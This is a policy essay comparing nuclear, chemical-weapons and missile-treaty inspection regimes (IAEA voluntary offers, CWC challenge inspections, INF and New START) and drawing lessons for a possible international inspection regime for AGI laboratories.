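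Britain has also limited its withdrawals of material from safeguards, though it kept the legal right to make them. In its 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the government announced that it would no longer withdraw fissile material for nuclear weapons, and that it would publish details of any small withdrawals for other purposes.

### Facilities offered and facilities inspected

The IAEA publishes a short safeguards statement each year but restricts circulation of the full implementation report. A law blog has posted several full reports, which include the counts for each state. The figures below come from the reports for 2014 (IAEA (2015)), 2018 and 2019. "Selected" means chosen for inspection, and the number selected in each state was the same in all three years.

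| State | Eligible 2014 | Eligible 2018 | Eligible 2019 | Selected | Inspections 2014 | Inspections 2018 | Inspections 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| France | 17 | 17 | 17 | 3 | 19 | 19 | 23 |
| Russia | 27 | 22 | 23 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 74 | 61 | 61 | 3 | 40 | 39 | 43 |
| United States | 289 | 292 | 273 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 424 | 417 | 400 | 11 | 78 | 70 | 79 |

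In 2019 the IAEA had selected fewer than three per cent of the facilities on offer. The number selected has barely changed since. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) lists ten across the five states, and Japan's Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) gives the same figure for 2024. When the Board considered the implementation report for 2025 in June 2026, the European Union's statement, published by the EEAS as *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), discussed at length Iran, Ukraine and small countries' outdated agreements but did not mention inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states.

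The long-run American figures are similar. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* page, last updated in December 2020, reports that more than 250 of its licensed facilities had been on the list at some time since 1980 and that the IAEA had inspected twelve of them. Four facilities, possibly including some of those twelve, were then in the lighter category and sent in accounting data.

Inspection time differs even more between states than the number of visits. In 2019 the IAEA spent 392 person-days inspecting the five states, including 200 in Britain, 110 in France, 11 in the United States and 4 in Russia. It spent 181 in Brazil and 1,103 in Iran. Some of that gap reflects suspicion of Iran, but Brazil was under no special investigation, and its nuclear industry, though much smaller than America's, received sixteen times as much inspection.

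The few selected sites are important, however. At the end of 2019 the safeguarded facilities in the five states held 10,941 significant quantities of plutonium that was not in used fuel, or roughly 88 tonnes at eight kilograms each. A year earlier, these states accounted for about a sixth of all nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, measured in significant quantities. The IAEA also concentrates its effort on the most sensitive technology, with three enrichment plants receiving 50 of the 79 inspections in 2019. An AI inspectorate with a small budget could likewise visit only the few largest training sites, provided that governments put those sites on the list.

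### What the annual conclusion asserts

Every year the IAEA reports what its inspectors found in the five states and what it concludes from those findings. In its report for 2018, the IAEA found "no indication of the diversion of nuclear material" under safeguards in the selected facilities. It concluded that this material had stayed in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn by the states as their agreements allowed.

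The IAEA reworded the finding in its report for 2020. The previous year's statement had used the word "diversion", as 核物質管理センター (2022), Japan's nuclear material control centre, points out in a note to its translation. The IAEA now reports "no indication of the undeclared withdrawal from safeguards of nuclear material", as in its statement for 2023. It left the wording of its conclusion unchanged in 2020 and repeated that conclusion for 2024.

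The newer wording describes the agreements more accurately. These five states have not promised to keep material out of weapons, so "diversion" wrongly suggests a broken promise. They can violate the duty to give notice, and the finding now refers to that duty.

The IAEA's conclusion still provides only limited assurance. It covers only material in the selected facilities, about ten of the several hundred on offer, and would remain true even if a government had properly notified the IAEA and then sent that material to a nuclear weapons factory. It also does not address undeclared activity, and the IAEA never concludes that *all* nuclear material in any of the five states remained in peaceful use.

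The background section of the statement gives slightly more detail. For 2018 it reports no withdrawals from selected facilities in France, Russia, Britain or the United States, which makes China the only one of the five that could have withdrawn material. For 2023 it names only France, Russia and Britain, which implies that both China and the United States withdrew something. The statement does not give the amounts or destinations. The material need not have gone to weapons, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

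A similar conclusion about an AGI laboratory might be that the models under inspection remained within the agreed rules or had been withdrawn as the agreement allowed. This could be accurate even in a year when the state had moved its most capable model into a military programme.

### Symbol or useful practice

Critics can fairly call the offers symbolic as a restraint on weapons, because the state decides which facilities to list, can remove them later, and has made no promise about what happens to material it takes back. Inspectors working under such an agreement could not establish that the United States or China had stopped making nuclear weapons.

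The low number of inspections supports that criticism less than it first appears to. In 2019 the United States offered 273 facilities and the IAEA selected one. The other 272 were available, but the IAEA decided that its limited money was better spent elsewhere. In choosing facilities, the IAEA considers whether a visit would satisfy the state's other legal commitments, provide useful experience with new methods or equipment, or make it cheaper to check material before export to a country with comprehensive safeguards. It does not consider whether a visit might catch the host state in a violation. The figures also leave out the sites that Washington excluded on security grounds, so one cannot tell from them how much the exclusion removes.

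The fairness argument for the agreement was stronger in the early years than it is now. By the end of 1984 the IAEA had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, either for full inspection or for the lighter category. A Japanese or German manufacturer could see its American competitors carrying at least part of the same burden. By 2019 the only American site on the inspection list was a storage facility. No US reactor, fuel plant or enrichment plant was being routinely inspected, so the agreement did little to show that inspection was compatible with commercial success. There was also less political need to show this, since nearly every country had already joined the treaty.

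The best evidence that the offers produced technical experience comes from a government-owned uranium-enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Gas centrifuges were sensitive because a description of a good design could help another country make weapons material. The Department of Energy put the plant on the eligible list in July 1983 and the IAEA selected it the following month. According to the State Department, IAEA activities there included occasional unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls for almost two years. The IAEA later used such visits at commercial centrifuge plants in other countries.

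Portsmouth resembles a state-owned AGI laboratory more closely than any power reactor does. The same government owned the plant, classified its technology and decided whether inspectors could enter, yet it accepted unannounced visits. The inspectors only had to check whether uranium was leaving the plant or being enriched beyond the declared level, which they could do without learning how to build a centrifuge. Safety inspectors at an AGI laboratory would need to learn far more. The department cancelled the project in June 1985, removed the nuclear material and took the plant off the list, so the visits ended too early to show how well the arrangement would have worked over decades.

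From 1993 the United States extended its voluntary offer agreement to material from its weapons programme. President Bill Clinton announced that the country would put material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors gained access to highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and plutonium at the Hanford site in Washington state, both of which had produced material for bombs. This led to more ambitious work with Russia on inspecting weapon material without revealing weapon designs. The agreement, written to reassure commercial rivals, gave officials a ready legal basis for letting inspectors into parts of the weapons complex, but only to inspect material that the government had already declared surplus.

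It is harder to establish whether the agreements also built a habit of accepting inspection. The British case suggests they may have, since the government negotiated a replacement for its offer when it could have let it lapse with its Euratom membership. But it also had commercial reasons, because countries that sell nuclear fuel and equipment often want assurance about where they will end up. Britain has had more than forty inspections a year with no public dispute over access, which shows that a nuclear-armed state can accept foreign inspectors at sensitive plants, but not how it would respond if an inspector asked for something it badly wanted to keep secret.

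If the United States and China made similar offers for AI, they would probably list commercial data centres and leave out laboratories that do defence work, most obviously any at Los Alamos. The offers might still persuade other countries to accept inspection of their own data centres, just as Johnson's offer was meant to persuade them to accept nuclear inspection. They would do little to reduce the risk from the most advanced models, because a government could withdraw those models from inspection just when safety inspectors had most reason to examine them.

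The duty to give notice could therefore be the most valuable part to copy from the American agreement. If a state had to name each model or data centre it removed, with the date and the amount of compute, other governments would learn that something had changed, even though they could not see what. The nuclear agreement already requires much the same for a facility under inspection. An AI version would have to drop the exception for "exceptional circumstances", because a government could otherwise use it for important removals.

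## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives broader inspection rights than any nuclear safeguards agreement. Any of its 193 members may demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any place on another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The same terms bind the United States, Russia and China, and none of them has a veto. Gade, a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant part of the Convention (Gade, 2013). No member has requested one since the Convention took effect in 1997.

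### Who can ask and who can stop it

Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), allows a member to request an inspection of any "facility or location" in another member's territory, or anywhere else under that member's control, to settle a question about compliance. The place need not appear in any declaration, so it could be a barracks, a university department or a rented warehouse.

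Only a government can request a challenge inspection; the OPCW's staff cannot start one themselves. Once a member has made a valid request, paragraph 10 of Article IX obliges the accused state to let the inspectors in, but they cannot force their way in if it refuses. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, argues in *Countering Iran’s Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) that the OPCW has no independent legal right to enter a suspected covert site if the state refuses. That is only half right, because the refusal would breach the state's obligation under Article IX.

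The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time, and the inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of all the Council's members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Blocking an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may take part in the decision. Eleven abstentions are enough to let an inspection proceed, or nine if both states sit on the Council. Iran was on the Council in early 2026 and held one of its vice-chairs, according to FDD, but it could not have voted on an inspection of its own sites. Russia has no seat. In November 2026 it failed to win one for the fourth time in a row, according to УНН's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026).

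The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has the opposite default, and an inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 council members vote for it. For an AI treaty, the choice of default could matter more than the length of notice. A major power can often find enough allies to deny its accuser a majority, but it would struggle to gather the votes of three-quarters of a council in half a day to block an inspection.

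### From the request to the report

Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. Most deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the "point of entry", usually an airport.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Request | The accuser names the state, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion |
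| Within 12 hours of the request | The Executive Council can stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the inspected state where the site is |
| Arrival | The inspectors reach the point of entry |
| By 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By 24 hours | The state accepts the accuser's perimeter or proposes another |
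| By 36 hours | The state brings the inspectors to the perimeter, where they begin watching the exits |
| By 108 hours | The state gives access inside the perimeter |
| The next 84 hours at most | The inspectors work on the site, unless the state agrees to more time |
| Within 72 hours of their return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| Within 30 days of the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

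The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the 12-hour notice, so the Council may have to vote knowing only what kind of site is at issue. When the accuser names the site, it gives coordinates to the nearest second if possible (about 30 metres on the ground) and a diagram of the perimeter it wants.

The state can propose a different perimeter, but it must contain the whole of the one requested, so the state can keep inspectors further from a building but cannot exclude the building. The two sides have 72 hours at the site to agree, after which the state's version stands. These 72 hours and the 36 allowed for the journey make up the 108-hour limit. With the 12-hour minimum notice included, a state that uses every deadline can keep inspectors out of the buildings for 120 hours, or five days, after learning which site they want to see.

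The state must give inspectors access much sooner at a chemical plant it has already declared. It must bring them to the perimeter within 24 hours and let them in after a briefing of no more than three hours. A register of data centres could shorten the delay under an AI treaty in the same way.

Monitoring the exits is meant to make the five-day delay acceptable. Inspectors may photograph and log traffic, take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the perimeter, and examine departing vehicles on negotiated terms. They may not search people leaving the site or their personal cars. This arrangement is reasonable for a chemical weapons plant, because a reactor vessel is too large to remove in a personal car, and nerve agent leaves residues in drains and ventilation ducts that are hard to remove in five days. It would not protect evidence at an AI laboratory, where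 an employee could carry a model's weights out on a pocket-sized storage device or send them over a network.

A state can reject a proposed inspector when the OPCW first circulates the name, but Part II of the Verification Annex bars it from removing anyone from the team once it has received notice of an inspection. The IAEA's routine inspections have no such protection against late objections. The team includes no nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. The requesting state may send an observer, whom the inspected state can refuse to admit, but the inspectors must record the refusal in their final report.

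### What a state may cover up

Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate managed access, as under the IAEA's Additional Protocol. The annex gives examples of what a state may do to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- put covers over displays, stores and equipment, including computers
- log off computer systems and turn off instruments that display data
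- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or their breakdown products, are present
- let inspectors choose only a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site

Limiting inspectors to a random selection of rooms concedes less than it seems to, provided that the inspectors make the selection and the state cannot move anything afterwards. Suppose a site has 40 rooms and the team may enter any 10. If one room holds the evidence, the team has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If four rooms do, the chance of missing all of them is (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 30 per cent, so the team has about a 70 per cent chance of entering at least one. The method works well against an activity that needs a lot of space but badly against one that needs very little.

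Limiting the analysis of samples to "listed chemicals", those in the Convention's three schedules, is more serious than it once was. The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, but the schedules do not include fentanyl, an opioid painkiller that Israel accuses Iran of putting into munitions. An instrument set to report only scheduled chemicals would not report fentanyl, even in large amounts. Inspectors at an AI laboratory could have the same problem if their instruments could detect only the training methods known when governments signed the AI treaty.

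A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern by other means. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If a closed hall contained a secret aircraft, the state could offer wipe samples from the floor drains and show that the ventilation has no filters for toxic gas. The aim is to show that the hidden object is unrelated to chemical weapons without revealing what it is.

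The state may also take whatever measures are "necessary to protect national security", but it may not use them to conceal a violation. Nobody at the site has the authority to decide whether a refusal is honest. The inspectors report how much access they received and whether it let them do their job, and the Executive Council then considers whether the state broke the Convention. Article IX has no equivalent of the clause that lets the IAEA's Board act on a finding that the agency "is not able to verify". A state that cooperates politely but hides a great deal could leave the Council with very little evidence to decide on.

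### From "anywhere, anytime" to negotiated entry

In April 1984 US Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that went much further than the final convention. It would have given inspectors unimpeded access, at 24 hours' notice, to any site that a government owned or controlled. The slogan was "anywhere, anytime". Soviet diplomats objected that the draft would expose their whole economy, which the state owned, while sparing private American companies. The United States later agreed to treat state-owned and private sites alike. The Soviet complaint is relevant to AI because a treaty that covered only state-owned laboratories would give governments a reason to leave the work in nominally private hands.

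In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory inspections with no right of refusal. The American military and intelligence agencies liked the idea much less once they had to consider Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites. In 1991 the United States, with Britain, Australia and Japan, proposed letting the inspected state negotiate the perimeter and limit what inspectors saw. Britain had meanwhile held practice inspections at its own military sites, and these suggested that covering sensitive items and choosing inspectors' routes carefully could protect most secrets. The final text of 1992 still required a state to admit inspectors but gave it a large say in what they would see.

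The United States backed away from its own proposal for intrusive inspections after the Soviet Union accepted it. Something similar could easily happen with AI. Governments risk little by proposing intrusive inspections that they expect a rival to reject, so their opening positions are poor evidence of what they would accept.

### What American law takes back

The Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not attach a national security exclusion like the one it later wrote into its Additional Protocol with the IAEA. Congress put limits on inspections into domestic law instead. The Senate attached conditions when it approved the Convention in 1997, and Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998.

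The most important provision lets the President deny a request to inspect any American facility if the President determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The act does not require the President to offer the inspectors an alternative. A refusal would be legal under American law but would still violate Article IX, because a state cannot use its own laws to excuse breaching a treaty.

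If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the US government needs a criminal search warrant, which a judge can issue only on evidence of probable cause. That evidence would have to come largely from the accuser, so a foreign government might have to let an American court see its intelligence about the site. The Convention partly accommodates the warrant requirement, since a state may take account of its constitutional rules on searches when deciding how much access to give. At a laboratory owned by the US government, the President's power would matter a great deal, but the warrant requirement probably would not, because the constitutional protection belongs to private owners.

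American law also forbids sending samples to a laboratory outside the country, so a laboratory in the United States would have to analyze them. The OPCW normally uses designated laboratories in different member states so that the accused state has no control over the result. The act also exempts research data from inspection unless the Convention requires access to them. If Congress wrote the same exemption into a future AI statute, it could cover nearly everything of interest at an AI laboratory.

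National law can also help inspectors, who usually need powers under it before they can use a treaty right inside a country. Australia's chemical weapons act covers challenge inspections in a separate division from routine ones (Australian Government, 1994). But any member can copy the American restrictions, and the United States would find it hard to criticise a government that did.

### Twenty-nine years without a request

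The Director-General told the Executive Council in July 2025 that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Nor had any member requested the related procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). FDD confirmed in February 2026 that members had still never used the challenge procedure, and no request had been reported by the end of November.

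Inspectors still train for challenge inspections by taking samples around live chemical agents and rehearsing interviews and difficult negotiations. But many member states have not done the necessary paperwork. By May 2025, 51 had not designated a point of entry and 107 had given the OPCW no information on radio frequencies. About a quarter had neither arranged the two-year visas that the Convention requires nor waived the need for them. A government could use such gaps to delay an inspection by a day or two without refusing anything.

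Money has since become a bigger problem. The United States had paid only about a fifth of the $17 million it owed for 2026, according to Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*. The OPCW had also emptied its reserve, and it planned to suspend part of its work from 1 December because of unpaid contributions, according to РИА Новости's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). Before requesting a challenge inspection, a member may ask the Director-General whether inspectors can leave at once, and by December 2026 the answer was less certain than it had been for years. The shortage cannot explain why no member requested a challenge inspection in the previous 28 years.

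### Why accusers have held back

The threat of inspection may deter some violations, but this is probably not the main reason states have not requested challenge inspections. A government that expects inspectors might decide that a secret weapons plant is not worth the risk. Israel's behaviour gives this some support, since it has signed the Convention but not ratified it, partly because it fears requests to inspect its nuclear sites, according to FDD. But if deterrence were the main reason, there would not be so many serious accusations. Syria joined in 2013, then kept part of its arsenal and used it. In May 2026, well over a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, as AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports.

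Since 2018 the US State Department has formally judged Iran to be violating the Convention, but NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview* notes that nobody has tried to settle the matter with a challenge inspection. The department first cited undeclared production facilities, transfers of weapons and a hidden stockpile. By 2020 its concern had shifted towards drugs that act on the central nervous system. The Trench's *Weaponisation of fentanyl* (2025) traces this change through the wording of the annual American reports. American officials have also named institutions, including Imam Hossein University, whose chemists sought kilograms of the sedative medetomidine from Chinese exporters in 2014. Iran calls such claims baseless and points out that the OPCW already inspects its relevant plants, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iranian Pharmaceutical Based Agents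 and the OPCW*.

One reason is that an inspection would probably be inconclusive. Inspectors would probably find sedatives in the university's chemistry department, but the Convention allows medical and protective research. The dispute is therefore about what the chemists intend, and five days would be enough to remove the papers that might reveal it. Iran could then cite the inconclusive official report for years. The United States and Israel can avoid that risk because they have other ways to act on their suspicions. The United States has imposed sanctions, and in June 2025 Israel bombed the Shahid Meisami research complex, which it describes as a chemical and nuclear weapons site. Israel could not have requested an inspection there because it is not a member of the Convention.

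The same risk is central to the debate over Syria in 2018. On 7 April, a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. As a member of the convention, Syria would have had to admit the inspectors. If it had refused, the coalition could have presented other governments with a clear violation.

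This argument has two difficulties. An inspection that used every deadline would have taken about eight and a half days from the notice to the team's departure, and the first report could have taken three more. That is fast for diplomacy but slower than the coalition wanted to move. The coalition also had reason to doubt the result. OPCW inspectors had visited the Barzah research centre, one of the three targets, twice in 2017 under a separate decision of the Executive Council, and had reported no activity inconsistent with Syria's obligations. If they were right, the missiles hit the wrong building, and if they had missed something, another visit might well have cleared it again. The article's argument is strongest if inspectors are good at finding what is there, but the munitions found in 2026 suggest that in Assad's Syria they often could not.

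A request can also expose the accuser's intelligence sources and methods. It must include all appropriate information on which the suspicion is based, and it goes to a Council where the accused state or its allies may have seats. A security service can sometimes work out which building has a leak from precise coordinates alone. If the accuser withholds information, the Council is more likely to consider the request unfounded. When the Council later reviews the inspection report, it can also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the costs.

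FDD also warns of retaliation, and the milder procedures in Article IX show how it might happen. A member can ask another to explain a suspicious situation, and the reply is due within 10 days. In October 2021 Western governments used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia replied two days later with a 235-page document and a list of questions for Germany, France and Sweden (Meier and Kelle, 2021). A challenge inspection might lead to a demand to visit a French or American military laboratory. Countries with many secret sites have the most to lose from such an exchange, and they also have the best intelligence about other countries.

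Even so, governments with a complaint about Russia keep sending written questions. In February 2026 five European countries announced that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin found in poison dart frogs. Russia rejected the charge (Meduza, *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note*, 2026) and argued that the substance falls outside the Convention (Kyiv Post, *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). On 5 March the same five countries sent a formal request for clarification through the Executive Council, probably about Navalny's death, and Russia replied eight days later. In May France was still writing to the Council about the exchange (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)*, 2026). A request for clarification is a weaker procedure than a challenge inspection, but it was more sensible here because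 inspectors would have had little to look for at a prison two years after the death.

A country that believes it has suffered a chemical attack can also invite the OPCW to its own territory, which requires no cooperation from the accused state. Britain did so after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, and Ukraine has done so during the war with Russia. Russia, which makes similar accusations against Ukraine, expects OPCW experts to visit in 2027, according to *Следствие везли* (Фенин, 2026). The OPCW says members have chosen to request such missions instead of challenge inspections. Inspectors on these missions can establish from victims' blood or grenade fragments that someone used a banned chemical, but they do not visit the place where the accused state made it.

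Invited missions would help less with AI safety. A laboratory that skips its safety tests may injure nobody abroad until something goes badly wrong, and until then no other country would have an incident site to show inspectors.

The record does not show how much each of these motives matters, because governments rarely explain requests they decide not to make. It does count against deterrence as the main explanation, since governments have made plenty of accusations and pursued them in other ways. The lack of requests also discourages new ones. After 29 years, the first would look like an extraordinary act of hostility, much as a special inspection does at the IAEA. Iranian activists have nevertheless called for one. In an open letter reported by Kayhan Life, they urged governments to seek the Executive Council's approval for a challenge inspection of Iran if its explanations proved inadequate.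 The Council's approval is not necessary, however, because one member's request is enough unless 31 Council members vote to stop the inspection.

An AI treaty could avoid some of this reluctance by giving each member a small number of short-notice visits to use every year without having to make an accusation. Visits would then be routine, and it would be unusual for a government to refuse one.

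## Inspections that governments accepted at military and nuclear sites

Two missile treaties gave Washington and Moscow quotas of routine inspections that required no accusation of a violation, and their inspectors made hundreds of short-notice visits to each other's bases. International inspectors have also worked inside chemical weapon destruction plants and civil nuclear power stations. The host government agreed to all these visits, except in the unusual case of a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation.

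### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them in front of each other's inspectors, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet. Each side could also make short-notice visits to the other's current and former missile bases and depots. The treaty text, on the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* page, allowed 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, about 185 in all.

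Under the INF Treaty, the United States carried out 540 inspections of all types in 13 years, and the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The Soviet side had more facilities to be inspected, with 133 declared against 31 on the American side. A State Department fact sheet (2001) lists 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side, but 851 is the sum of 540 and 311, so the fact sheet probably lists the total as the American count by mistake.

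The short-notice visits did not include missile factories, but each country could station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals, where a factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed container.

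The treaty set out how they could do this:

1. The Soviet side declared every shipment big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage, and stated whether it contained a missile of at least that size.
2. The Americans could weigh and measure any departing vehicle. They had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly held no such missile, they could look inside, and the Soviet side had to prove that any large covered object was something else.
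4. If the vehicle did hold one, they could measure the canister from outside and take an image of its contents.
5. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened at the front and look in, but the missile stayed inside.

All large vehicles had to use one gate, which had one road and one railway line. The inspectors could patrol the fence but not enter the plant. They learned the dimensions of what came out but very little about how the Soviet Union made it.

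Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could similarly count AI chips going in, though not model weights going out.

Even willing partners took a long time to get the equipment working. The American X-ray machine, CargoScan, was still unfinished a year after the inspectors arrived. In March 1990 a missile left Votkinsk by train while the two sides were arguing over whether the machine was ready, and the inspectors could only protest. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point.

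The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. They measured cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres. Production of the Pershing motors had ended in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect, and the United States offered the plant for the sake of reciprocity. The two countries had similar rights, but the Soviet Union bore the greater burden because it was exposing a factory that still assembled one of its newest missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the detailed arrangements at each plant influenced those at the other, so officials had to consider whether they would accept at home what they wanted abroad.

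The inspectors visited only declared sites, which was a serious weakness. They did not find the banned SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had supplied to East Germany without declaring them under the treaty. East Germany disclosed the missiles in 1990.

INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), but they could no longer use X-ray imaging, which START did not allow. Russia by then had no equivalent post in the United States. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* explains that this was because the Americans had stopped making the missile that would have justified one. This one-sided monitoring lasted until START expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, included no permanent monitoring of factory gates.

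### New START's full quotas and sudden end

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It gave each side 18 inspections a year, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Ten were for bases with deployed weapons and eight for sites with only non-deployed ones.

At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, a number that satellites could not provide. The inspectors chose a missile, the hosts removed its nose cone, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

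The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Their full quotas for nine years would have totaled 324, so they evidently used almost every visit available before the pandemic. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Rose Gottemoeller, who ran arms control at the State Department, told reporters in 2012 that the Americans often announced an inspection a day after the Russians did, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

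The two governments agreed to stop inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, complaining that travel restrictions denied its own inspectors equal access. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. He also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and objected to letting inspectors into them. The United States then stopped facilitating Russian inspections on its territory (State Department (2023)). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

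Both countries could still observe each other from space, but they could no longer verify each other's warhead numbers. According to NTI's *The End of New START*, three consecutive American reports stated that the United States could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit without inspections. American analysts thought that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* attributes that estimate to national technical means.

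In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year, but without verification. By then, at least, Russia found foreign inspectors harder to accept than the limits. Governments might likewise promise to limit AI training but refuse to let a rival check that they comply.

The leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed on 19 November 2026 to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has never joined an agreement limiting its strategic nuclear arms, so it has no experience of the reciprocal missile inspections that Washington and Moscow conducted for three decades. It has, however, received inspectors from the IAEA and the OPCW.

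### Watching chemical weapons being destroyed

OPCW inspectors had much deeper access at chemical weapon destruction plants than American inspectors had at Votkinsk. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them stay inside a plant throughout the active phase of destruction. They check weapons arriving from storage against the state's declaration, follow them through the process, and use cameras, instruments and samples to confirm that the plant has destroyed both the chemical agent and the munitions.

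The OPCW verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agent. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States had declared nearly 28,000 tonnes. On 7 July 2023, at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, it destroyed the last weapon in any declared national stockpile, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin.

In 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, Congress ordered the Army to destroy most of its chemical weapons, partly because they were obsolete and some were leaking. Inspectors would therefore learn little from them that the Army still needed to protect. OPCW inspectors kept working at the American plants during the pandemic and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while New START inspections were suspended. A state that wants to get rid of a weapon has its own reasons to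 continue and also benefits when outsiders confirm that the weapon has been destroyed.

Verification did not make Russia or the United States keep to the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable. Both missed the final deadline of April 2012, the United States by more than eleven years. Other members complained, and the OPCW demanded regular progress reports, but neither country faced a penalty.

The 72,304 tonnes also count only the chemical weapons that governments declared. In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

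An AI inspectorate could watch a government crush surplus chips in much the same way, but it could not confirm that staff had deleted every copy of a model.

### Nuclear safety by invitation

None of these inspectors assessed whether a dangerous technology was being run safely. International safety review is most developed in civil nuclear power.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only land-based civil power plants and the storage and waste facilities on the same site that are directly related to their operation. It excludes submarine reactors, military plutonium reactors and weapons laboratories. Members normally meet every three years. Before each meeting, each government submits a report on its plants, and other governments send written questions. At the meeting, officials discuss the answers in groups of countries. The discussions are confidential, and governments may withhold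 information on national security grounds. Nobody inspects the plants to check the reports, and the convention contains no penalties.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have set a stronger standard for new reactors and required safety upgrades at existing ones. The United States and several other governments opposed it. In 2015 the convention's members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not binding. Even for civil reactors, governments would discuss safety with foreigners but would not accept a new obligation to pay for improvements.

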